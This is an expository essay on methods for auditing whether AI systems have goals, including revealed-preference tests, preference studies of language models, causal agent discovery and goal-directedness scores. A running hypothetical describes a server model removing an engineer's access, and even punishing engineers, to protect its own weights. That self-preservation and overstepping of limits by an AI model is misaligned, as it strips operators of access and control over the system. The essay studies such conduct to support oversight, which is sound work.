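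The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that always values more of the goods explains it. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) adds that checking this takes only a simple linear programme. For each choice t, with prices p_t and bundle x_t, we look for a utility level u_t and a positive number λ_t, which is the value of an extra hour that night. For every pair of choices they must satisfy

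u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t · (x_s − x_t).

In the first case, each night's bundle would have taken two hours less on the other night, so the conditions are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. These can't both hold, because each utility would have to be lower than the other. In the second case, each bundle would have taken four hours more, so the conditions are u₂ ≤ u₁ + 4λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 4λ₂, and equal utilities satisfy both.

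The test needs no list of candidate goals, but it assumes that more is better. Without that assumption, a constant utility function would fit every record, as it did in Amin and Singh's experiments. The assumption also excludes some real goals. A model whose goal was to do as little useful work as possible while filling its four hours would run two scans on Monday and two backups on Tuesday, which the test counts as inconsistent. The auditor would wrongly conclude that no goal fits the model's choices.

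### How often random choices pass

A pass means little if almost any choices would have passed. Suppose the model can run part of a job, and each day it picks at random among the ways of filling its four hours. Monday's choice would also fit into Tuesday's four hours only if it includes at most 4/3 backups out of a possible four, which happens a third of the time. Likewise, Tuesday's choice would fit into Monday's four hours only if it includes at most 4/3 scans, which also happens a third of the time. A violation requires both, so its probability is 1/9, and random choices pass eight times in nine.

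More nights make the test harder. If the auditor repeats each kind of night n times, random choices pass with probability 1 − (1 − (2/3)ⁿ)². That is about 25% for five nights of each kind and about 3% for ten. (GARP treats different choices on identical nights as ties.)

But changing only the number of hours available isn't enough. If she gives the model four hours one night and eight the next, and the jobs take as long as before, then any set of jobs that fills eight hours won't fit into the shorter night. No two choices can conflict, so even a thousand such nights wouldn't show whether the model's choices fit a goal.

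Passing the test, even with a demanding set of budgets, only rules out random choice. A scheduler that always gives half its time to each of two jobs passes every such test, because that rule happens to maximise x times y. Yet the scheduler runs a one-line program, so when a system passes, an auditor still has to compare a description of it as an agent with a mechanical description, as Orseau and colleagues do.

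Failing the test isn't decisive either, since people usually fail it. *GARP-EFM* (2026) applies it to an experiment in which 154 people each made choices under 50 budgets, and only 20 (13%) satisfied GARP. Researchers therefore often measure how far the choices are from passing. The usual score is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). *Revealed Rationality* (2026) defines it by shrinking the budgets, so that a choice counts as preferred only to bundles that cost at most a fraction e of what the system spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which the choices pass. In the inconsistent case above, each rejected bundle cost half of what the model spent, so the CCEI is 0.5.

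A high CCEI can be less impressive than it sounds. Random choices on the original two nights average above 0.94, because most of them pass outright. An auditor who reports a score should also report what random choices would have scored on the same budgets.

### GPT's budgets and 500 outcomes

Economists began giving language models such budgets soon after ChatGPT appeared. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) used 25 decisions in each domain, checked them against GARP and calculated a CCEI for each domain. Later work cites it as one of several experiments in which models chose rationally in small, constrained tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) urges caution about this literature because the results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the domain. It recommends the tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that it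 has a stable utility function.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used direct comparisons instead of budgets, on a much larger scale. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and, for most experiments, asked each question ten times.

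They fitted a model in which every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of preferring x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, for example, the language model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. The fit improved as the language models got larger. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, became rarer, and their estimated probability fell below 1% for the largest models. If every comparison were a coin toss, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, so the larger models were clearly not answering at random.

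Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utility models assigned to a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, with the average utility of its possible results. The two were closer in larger models. In another experiment, they described short processes in which an early state makes a good or bad ending more likely. The value larger models placed on the early states more closely matched the value they placed on the endings, but this pattern disappeared when the stated probabilities were unrealistic. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

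The evidence for a consistent ranking is strong, but a system can rank outcomes consistently without having a goal. A table that scored each outcome by how favourably people write about it would never produce a cycle. It would also score an early state by the ending it usually leads to, if people write about early states that way. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspect that larger models' utilities resemble each other because their training data overlap.

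Their most striking result was that GPT-4o appeared willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This interpretation depends on how the model understood the question. The prompt describes the options as observations about the world, so a model could answer by saying which piece of news is better rather than whom it would save. News that somebody survived a disease also implies that somebody caught it, which is more alarming in a country where the disease is rare.

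### Order, wording and context

Some models often answered "A" whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference. GPT-4o, for instance, chose "A" in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car, but consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. They also found that averaging over both orders made utilities fit the answers better.

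That reading is plausible for the car, but averaging would improve the fit even if the preference for "A" did not come from indifference. A model with a fixed bias toward "A" that only a large difference between the outcomes could overcome would give the same answers. Its choices would then depend partly on an option's position, and no utility function over the outcomes can represent that dependence.

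Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings stayed highly correlated across translation into other languages, typing errors, different phrasings and labels, and a preceding log of unrelated software work. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that such checks leave out changes of task, which happen constantly in real use. They had five models choose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, either with no context or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They presented every pair in both orders, ten times each in every setting, so each model made 122,500 choices.

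The rankings were broadly similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. Saving lives, for example, generally ranked above receiving money. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

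Models' answers to moral dilemmas are similarly sensitive to how the prompt is written. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment whose prompt named each scenario without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and always offered "Yes" before "No". When the prompt avoided these features, GPT-4o gave utilitarian answers to the trolley problem 99–100% of the time, as OpenAI's reasoning models did. The paper also cites earlier findings that formatting alone can change a model's results by up to 76 percentage points.

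These reversals are evidence against a single utility function over outcomes alone. An auditor could make the answers consistent by counting the context as part of the outcome, so that saving a life in a school essay and saving one in a Reddit post are different outcomes. But with enough such detail, no answers could conflict, just as every policy on the small server passed once the state recorded the last command. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether a new context changes what a model prefers or only what it infers the user expects.

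### Does consistency imply a goal?

A well-known line of reasoning in AI safety infers goals from consistency using "coherence arguments". Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* summarises them as the claim that anyone who departs from expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and certainly does better in at least one situation. The model that spent eight hours on four hours' work followed a dominated strategy. According to this reasoning, if advanced AI systems avoid such waste, they will behave as if they maximised a utility function, and so they will be goal-directed.

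Shah rejects the last step. Whatever a system has done, some utility function ranks exactly that history above every other, so the system's behaviour maximises that function. Every behaviour is therefore coherent, including behaviour that isn't goal-directed, so coherence can't imply goal-directedness. Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair shows the same for policies.

GARP does exclude some behaviour, because it allows utility to depend only on the goods and requires more of them to be better. If utility could depend on the whole history, two scans on Monday and two backups on Tuesday might maximise it, in which case the extra four hours would not be wasted. Shah's argument does not invalidate the test, but it means the auditor has to justify this restriction by explaining why a goal would concern the number of jobs done and not their order.

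Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that a system may face pressure to abandon behaviour even if that behaviour is consistent with coherence arguments. A system that cares about backups and scans ends up with fewer of both when it chooses inconsistently. If it notices this and can change, it has a reason to become more consistent, and it may come to pursue its goals more single-mindedly.

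Grace's reply is a good reason to expect weakly goal-directed systems to become more strongly goal-directed. It doesn't help an auditor establish that a system has goals, because the pressure works only on a system that already cares about something. Training might push a system without goals in the same direction, depending on what the training rewards.

Penalising long explanations would count against a utility function that spells out an entire history, which is another possible objection to Shah, but it would favour simple devices as well as simple goals. The half-and-half scheduler is such a device, and its choices are as consistent as any agent's.

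### Answers and actions

When a language model answers "B", usually a researcher just records the letter, whereas a shopper takes home what she chooses. Mazeika and colleagues tried to get closer to action with open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But the answers don't affect any painting, so this result shows that two kinds of answer agree, not that the model would act to bring about the outcome it prefers.

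Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferred outcomes affect how well a model works. They first obtained seven models' rankings of religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, which replicated the earlier finding of consistent preferences.

They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome was near the top of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in the other. Three language models judged each pair of texts without seeing the promises.

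| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing. The models wrote no better when they could save 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake.

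A model might ignore the promise because it doesn't believe in the sponsor, so the experiment could have missed a real preference. The harmful outcomes show that wording about consequences can affect the work, but training against harmful content could cause that reaction whether or not the model believes anything will happen. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most advanced models because of the cost.

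Still, the experiment is good evidence against treating these rankings as motives without further tests. It is much weaker evidence that the models have no goals, because a model whose goal is to do what its user asks would respond to a plea for effort and ignore the sponsor.

Stated preferences do predict some behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Giving advice is more like answering the original preference questions than putting effort into a task is, because the model again says which option is better.

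The budget test on the server avoids part of this problem, because the backups and scans run when the model schedules them, so its choices have consequences. The auditor can check whether a utility function over those consequences fits its choices. But the model might still be scheduling by habit. To learn whether it schedules backups because of what they achieve, she would have to change what a backup achieves and see whether the schedule changes.

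## Changing what actions lead to and watching the response

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) base a definition on this kind of experiment. They propose defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

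The definition applies even to a system that makes only one choice between two options. Orseau and colleagues' comparison is of little use for such a system, because a mechanical description of one choice is as short as it can be. But the system may still choose differently when the consequences change.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Its choice D is left or right. The floor is icy, so its final position X matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square with probability 0.1. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

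0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese should therefore go right.

D, X and U describe a single trial. Kenton and colleagues give each a mechanism variable, which describes the rule that produces its value. The mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism of X is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism of U is where the cheese usually lies. If an experimenter moves the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on a rule, she changes only that trial, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. If she moves it in every trial and lets the mouse learn, she changes the mechanism of U. The definition concerns changes to mechanisms, which the system can find out about.

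If the cheese is usually on the left, with probability 0.9, the success probabilities for going left and right swap, and the mouse should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice makes the mouse slip three times in four. If the probability that the cheese is on the right falls only to 0.6, however, going right still succeeds 55% of the time and going left 45%. The mouse should still go right, so an experimenter who tried only this change would see no response even if the mouse were goal-directed.

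### How the algorithm finds decisions and utilities

For each pair of variables, the discovery algorithm holds all variables outside the pair fixed, changes one of the two and checks whether the other responds. If it does, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first to the second. In the mouse example, it draws arrows from the mechanisms for the ice and the cheese to the mouse's decision rule. The rule therefore depends on what will happen after the mouse chooses, including whether it slips or finds the cheese.

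The algorithm then checks whether the mouse values its position in itself. To test this, the experimenter gives out cheese with the same probability wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that only wants cheese then has no reason to adjust to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to cheese. Getting the cheese leads to nothing else in this model, so the mouse's response to the cheese's location passes this check.

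That response must also depend on the mouse's choice having an effect. The experimenter now lets the mouse set off, then picks it up and drops it in a random square. If the mouse's choice no longer depends on where the cheese lies, the algorithm marks the arrow from cheese to decision rule as "terminal". It labels the variable at the start of a terminal arrow a utility and the one at the end a decision. It therefore correctly identifies the mouse's direction as a decision made to get the cheese.

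This last check excludes a clockwork mouse with a magnet in its nose and a steel plate under the cheese. The toy turns towards the cheese wherever it lies, but would do so even if somebody always dropped the toy in a random square afterwards. A living mouse might do the same, since it would have nothing to lose. Kenton and colleagues rule this out by assuming that agents never change their rule without a reason. They also assume that agents respond optimally to every change, that the experimenter can set each mechanism freely, and that every decision is suitably connected to a utility. Under these assumptions and one more about mechanisms, they prove that the algorithm finds the right graph. Without these assumptions, it may identify decisions where there are none.

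Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to the experiment, because assuming that the mouse responds optimally fixes its planner. Without that assumption, a planner that ignores its utility function can still account for everything the mouse does in the altered mazes. Kenton and colleagues include adapting to consequences in their definition of "agent", which doesn't refute that explanation.

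### Does the policy adapt, or the process that made it?

A thermostat adapts to a rewired heater only if we count its manufacturer as part of the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. Engineers usually freeze the policy after training, so it doesn't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. They consider this an insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

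Drawing the wider boundary can reveal a goal nobody intended. Earlier researchers had proposed training a content recommender on clicks predicted from a model of each user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. But engineers often build that model from past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommended content, the user model would change, and so would the trained recommender. On Kenton and colleagues' account, this dependence can mean that the recommender is influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

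Learning that a model's training process is an agent is less useful to an auditor who wants to know what the model on the server will do next week, since nobody will retrain it by then. But even with frozen weights, the model can respond to what it reads. If she adds a note to the server's documentation saying that the weights are now on another machine, the model may issue different commands. If it does, its rule for choosing commands after reading the note differs from its earlier rule, even though one fixed rule still covers all possible inputs, including notes. The auditor needs the narrower description, which covers only the commands issued after the model reads the note, though a lookup table with entries for the note would also pass a test based on it.

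### Choosing the variables

The algorithm identifies which variables are decisions and which are utilities, but someone must first choose the variables and specify which are mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on this choice. If the true utility is missing from the list, the algorithm instead labels whatever leads directly to that utility as a utility. An auditor who recorded permissions but not the state of the weights could therefore conclude that the model values permissions for their own sake.

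The investigator would correctly conclude that the system has a goal but misidentify it. The algorithm can find a decision from only the utility or some variable on the path to it, provided that she can change that variable's mechanism enough to alter the best policy and the system can respond. The choice of variables therefore matters less for detecting an agent than for identifying its goal.

The choice of variables also affects how many agents the algorithm finds. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic rates each action by predicting how much reward it will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest rating. With all the variables included, the algorithm finds two agents, an actor that pursues high ratings and a critic that pursues accurate ones. With fewer variables, it finds one agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues consider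 both descriptions accurate.

The algorithm also makes some errors that better variables wouldn't fix. It merges a person and a robot who share a utility into one agent, and it can overlook an agent that affects its own utility only by changing how others behave. For example, the model on the server might punish engineers who touch its weights, so that they learn not to. The punishments protect the weights only by changing the engineers' policy, and the algorithm holds that policy fixed while it looks for a response.

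Finally, its result is only yes or no. A mouse that responds to the slightest change in the ice gets the same arrow as one that responds only when the ice makes it slip nearly every time. With real data, the auditor also has to decide how large a difference counts as a response, because with enough trials even a trivial difference will be statistically significant. The auditor should therefore report how much the behaviour changed and after which changes.

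### Rats and spoiled sugar

Psychologists use similar experiments to distinguish an animal's goal-directed actions from its habits. In outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes the reward less appealing after training. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) summarises the first such experiment with induced illness. Adams and Dickinson, who published it in 1981, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. One group then ate pellets and became ill from an injection of lithium chloride, several times. The other group had the pellets and the illness at separate times. The first group ate fewer pellets as a result. When both groups returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, the first group also pressed it less.

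The lever has to deliver nothing during the devaluation test, because a rat that pressed from habit could otherwise taste the pellets and learn to stop. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with a spoiled reward pressed as often as the others while no reward came, but less often once it did. Kenton and colleagues' definition is more lenient, since their mouse may learn from repeated trials. A rat that stops only after tasting the pellets adapts by their definition, even though its earlier pressing was habitual by the devaluation test.

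A rat can also fail the test because it doesn't yet know that the reward has lost its value. Balleine and colleagues trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and pressing a lever or the reverse, for a sugar solution. Half of the rats received lithium chloride right after their only session with sugar, and the other half received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, with no reward, the first group performed the second action less than the other group but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again before the test did perform the first action less.

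Balleine and colleagues conclude that the earlier action depends on the value the rat has experienced, while the later one depends on a Pavlovian process, a simpler effect of learned associations with the reward. The later action therefore gives weaker evidence of a goal, even though it responded more readily.

Contingency degradation breaks the link between an action and its reward without making the reward less valuable. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats have two levers, and the outcome of one lever also arrives free. A rat that presses that lever to get its outcome now has less reason to press it. Comparing the two levers helps rule out the possibility that the rat is pressing less only because it is less hungry or more tired. In *The Effects of Methylphenidate on Goal-directed Behavior*, seventeen rats of one strain came to prefer the lever whose outcome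 did not also arrive free, while eleven rats of a strain used to model ADHD showed no clear preference.

The rats in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* did not change their pressing in either test. They kept working for food they had largely stopped eating, even when they got it in the same box.

### Spoiling a language model's reward

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a version of outcome devaluation for AI agents, but published results of such a test on a language model are hard to find. In a loosely similar study of goal drift, *Technical Report* (2025) gave language-model agents one goal and later switched them to another. The longer the first phase lasted, the further the agents drifted from the new goal. When the agents that drifted stated their goal, they nearly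 always gave a mixture of the two. This looks a little like habit, but an agent that mixes two goals may still be pursuing outcomes.

Unlike a rat, a language model has been trained on text about how people behave when their circumstances change. Suppose the auditor tells the model that its weights have moved, and it stops removing the engineer's access. It may have stopped because removing her access no longer protects the weights, or because a story containing such a notice would continue that way. Schulz and Scheuber call the second possibility the extrapolation explanation. They examined 43 studies that had applied psychiatric terms to a machine or induced a comparable state in one, and found that none had ruled out this explanation.

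One suggested check is to ask models from other developers to predict the result. In one study, GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and lower again after a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes for a human reader, so the scores don't show whether GPT-4 was in an anxiety-like state or only continuing the text. Likewise, a model that really wanted to protect its weights would do what other models predicted, so a correct prediction wouldn't rule out that goal. The auditor would learn more from a change that no text announces, such as a removal command that stops working, because the model would have to discover it from the results of its own commands. She can also run an identical copy for which the command still works, a comparison that is impossible in experiments on rats.

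*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 workshop paper, requires more of a system than adaptation. It proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about goals. A lookup table that covered every change could adapt without such a mechanism, so these tests can't rely only on what the system does.

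### Which outcome should the auditor change?

If a rat pressed a lever because it liked the click, it would keep pressing after the experimenter spoiled the food pellets, and she would wrongly conclude that it was acting out of habit. To choose what to spoil, she needs a shortlist of outcomes the animal might be working for. She doesn't need to know how much it values each outcome, or even whether it wants the outcome or wants to avoid it. For example, a mouse would change direction when cheese was moved whether it liked the cheese or hated it.

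On the server, the auditor can make changes that affect some candidate goals but not others. The table covers the case where the model is competent and knows about each change.

| What the auditor changes | Model protecting its weights | Model tightening security | Model continuing a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights move to another machine | Stops removing access | Continues | Continues |
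| The engineer's job now requires sudo | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| The removal command no longer affects anything | Stops | Stops | Continues |

If she made only the first change, she could mistake a model that is tightening security for one that is continuing a pattern. The last change separates the command from every outcome it might have served, so it needs no shortlist and avoids much of Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about listing goals. If the model stops, she has evidence that it was acting for some outcome, though she doesn't know which.

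That evidence is limited because an agent may keep issuing a useless command if it loses nothing by doing so. She should therefore attach a disadvantage to the command, such as a delay to the model's other work. A model whose goal is to leave a particular entry in the log would still carry on, because the command produces that entry. And a device might stop only because it follows a rule against repeating commands that fail.

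### What past behaviour leaves open

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove limits on how well an auditor could predict the results of these experiments from logs, even for a system that everyone accepts is an agent. They assume that the system has a world model, meaning a set of beliefs about what causes what, and that it chooses whatever maximises expected utility according to that model. They also assume that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the training environment, and that the observer knows those effects and the utility.

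In their example, an AI system chooses between drugs A and B. During training, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Drug B works for all of these patients and drug A for half. Across all patients, B works for 60% and A for 40%, so the system prefers B. It then moves to a clinic where every patient takes another medicine that brings their blood pressure to that level.

The observer knows what the system believes about patients who would have had this blood pressure anyway. They make up 40% of patients, and B works for them 50 percentage points more often than A, so they add 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to B's advantage. The remaining 60% never had this blood pressure in training. The system might believe that only A would now work for them, or that only B would, so they add anything from −0.6 to 0.6. B's total advantage is therefore between −0.4 and 0.8, and the observer can't rule out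 either drug. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit all the training data. In the new clinic, one predicts that B will work for 80% of patients and A for 20%, while the other predicts 40% for B and 80% for A.

The same reasoning shows when a prediction is possible. Let f be the share of training cases in which the new condition already held, and a the advantage of the better option in those cases. If the decision doesn't affect the condition and the system sees nothing else about each case, its advantage in the new setting is at least

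f × a − (1 − f).

The observer can rule out the worse option only if this is above zero. With f = 0.4, the advantage a would have to exceed 1.5, which is impossible because utility runs from 0 to 1. With f = 0.9, an advantage of just over 0.11 is enough. Past behaviour therefore predicts the system's choice only if the new condition was already common. Evidence from several environments narrows the bounds. But if the observer and the system know that the cause of blood pressure has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any option from the system's behaviour.

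Some of a system's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour, even in the training environment. Under one definition of fairness, a patient would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour can't establish whether a system believes this about a patient. Behaviour does limit what the system could believe about the harm its decisions cause.

These results mean that even if the auditor is right about the model's goal, a long record of it protecting its weights on one machine may not predict what it will do after the weights are moved. She has to move them and watch what it does. If it keeps removing the engineer's access, it may still be trying to protect its weights but believe that the old copy matters. Bellot and colleagues assume that the system has a world model. Whether systems that adapt well must have one is a separate question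 about their internals.

### Goals that look the same during training

Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that has learned to pursue a proxy, something that usually accompanies the intended outcome. Suppose the proxy is present in at least 90% of the cases in which a drug works. The lower limit on B's advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.64, and the lower limit on A's advantage from −0.8 to −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the intended outcome, both limits fall to −1, and behaviour in training gives no information about the choice in the new clinic.

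In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one, because both goals led to the same behaviour in training. The standard example is a video-game player trained on levels where a coin always lies at the far right. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level require the same moves, so MEG can't distinguish the two goals from those levels alone. When someone moves the coin, the player may run past it.

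That would show that the player isn't after the coin, but not whether it has a goal. A device that always runs right would also run past the coin, just as a rat acting from habit keeps pressing a lever for spoiled food. If the coin were the only goal on an auditor's shortlist, she would mistake a player whose goal is to reach the end for such a device.

She could next build a level that ends on the left. If the player heads for the new end, it was probably trying to reach the end all along. If it runs into the right-hand wall, it may have no goal, or it may never have learned to play a level in that direction.

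## Telling a weak goal from a weak ability

When a system fails to reach an outcome, it may lack the ability, lack the goal, or be pursuing another goal. Suppose the company tells the model on the server to restore the engineer's administrator access, and the next morning she still doesn't have it. The model may have lacked the skill to edit the permission file, it may have dropped the task halfway, or it may have the goal of keeping her locked out.

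Most scores of goal-directedness don't distinguish a weak goal from a weak ability. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time gets the same MEG score whether it has little appetite or a poor sense of smell. Arghal and colleagues raise the same problem for language models, which may fail consistently because their capabilities are limited rather than because they lack the goal.

An auditor can't measure a model's ability first, because the usual idea of an ability already involves trying. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which having a capability means that the system would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". So the auditor has to assume that the model is trying when she measures its ability, even though she can't tell whether it is trying without already knowing what it can do.

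### Comparing a model with its own best

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to escape this circle by testing each ability separately, in tasks so small that a model should need little motivation to do them well. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and score it as

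GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of random actions, and R* is the best average result that the model's own abilities allow.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 13 cm, the model's towers average 15 cm, and with full use of its measuring skill it could average 16 cm. Its score is (15 − 13)/(16 − 13), or 0.67. If another model also averages 15 cm but measures so badly that it could do no better, it scores 1.

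A score of 0 means the model did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities. If a model's abilities are so poor that its best performance would be no better than chance, the formula divides by zero, so it can't be used to detect a goal in a system that is too weak to act on it.

### Building towers

Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model reasons in writing and then issues a command, such as measuring a block or stacking it on another. Height readings have a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and the researchers tell the model in the prompt that it can take several. One reading of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, roughly the average gap between neighbouring heights in a set of five. Averaging sixteen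 readings reduces the error to 0.2 cm.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Choose such an arrangement and build it | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
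| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights | All five |

In the plan-and-execute task, the environment replaces a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and adds a distracting Wikipedia excerpt to a fifth of its own replies.

To estimate R* for the first task, Everitt and colleagues ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors. A simulation then takes the true heights from a tower task, adds errors drawn from this record, picks the two blocks that seem tallest and calculates their true combined height. R* is the average of this height over 10,000 simulations. For the other tasks, the simulation also accounts for how many arrangements the model listed and how well it evaluated, picked and built them.

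They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task and subtask. They left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies. They dropped runs that the model failed to finish, usually after about 100 steps. This could make a model that wanders off the task look better than it is, though the newer models rarely failed to finish.

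### Less care in larger tasks

Every model took significantly fewer readings of each block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, then went ahead without them and built worse towers than it could have.

A long conversation can make a model less accurate. To test this explanation, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so length wasn't the full explanation. However, Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse in some of the longer conversations.

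The scores also differed from task performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to what their abilities allowed, so they scored very highly. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a given arrangement almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the other models in the full task, so their scores were lower.

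The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues added two tests of persistence, similar to those psychologists use to measure motivation in people. In one, a tower of up to fifteen blocks collapses and the model can rebuild it or give up. The other counts how many readings a model takes before it settles on a height. Both tests produced a similar order, with exceptions among the Gemini models. But persistence can be a misleading measure, because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command.

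Encouragement made a modest difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of its estimated best.

Everitt and colleagues stress that most models weren't fully goal-directed. In *GDM paper*, a short online commentary, Thomas Kwa stresses how close the best ones came. He puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and considers the measure mostly saturated. Both descriptions fit the results, but newer models could hardly score much higher on this test, so they need harder tasks. All the scores are for models from early 2025 or before, so we can't assume that today's models cut the same corners.

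In grid experiments published in February 2026, Arghal and colleagues also tried to tell a weak goal from a weak ability. They first gave GPT-OSS-20B standard capability tests. They then varied the grids, including in ways that didn't change the difficulty, and compared the model's moves with the best route and with its decoded beliefs about the grid. Its success depended predictably on the grid's difficulty, as one would expect of a model with limited ability, but objects that resembled the goal also affected its moves. Because the experiments used a different measure from the block tasks, they don't show how newer models would score on those tasks.

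### Assigned goals and the model's own

The prompt supplies the goal in all these experiments, so a high score shows that a model uses its abilities for a goal someone has given it. A high score is some evidence against a single fixed habit, since the same model builds one tall tower or two equal ones depending on the prompt. But a program written specifically for these tasks could also score 1.

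Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't measure any goals the model has of its own. Even if the model on the server scores close to 1 at tightening security as instructed, it could also be protecting its weights, because removing the engineer's access may serve both goals.

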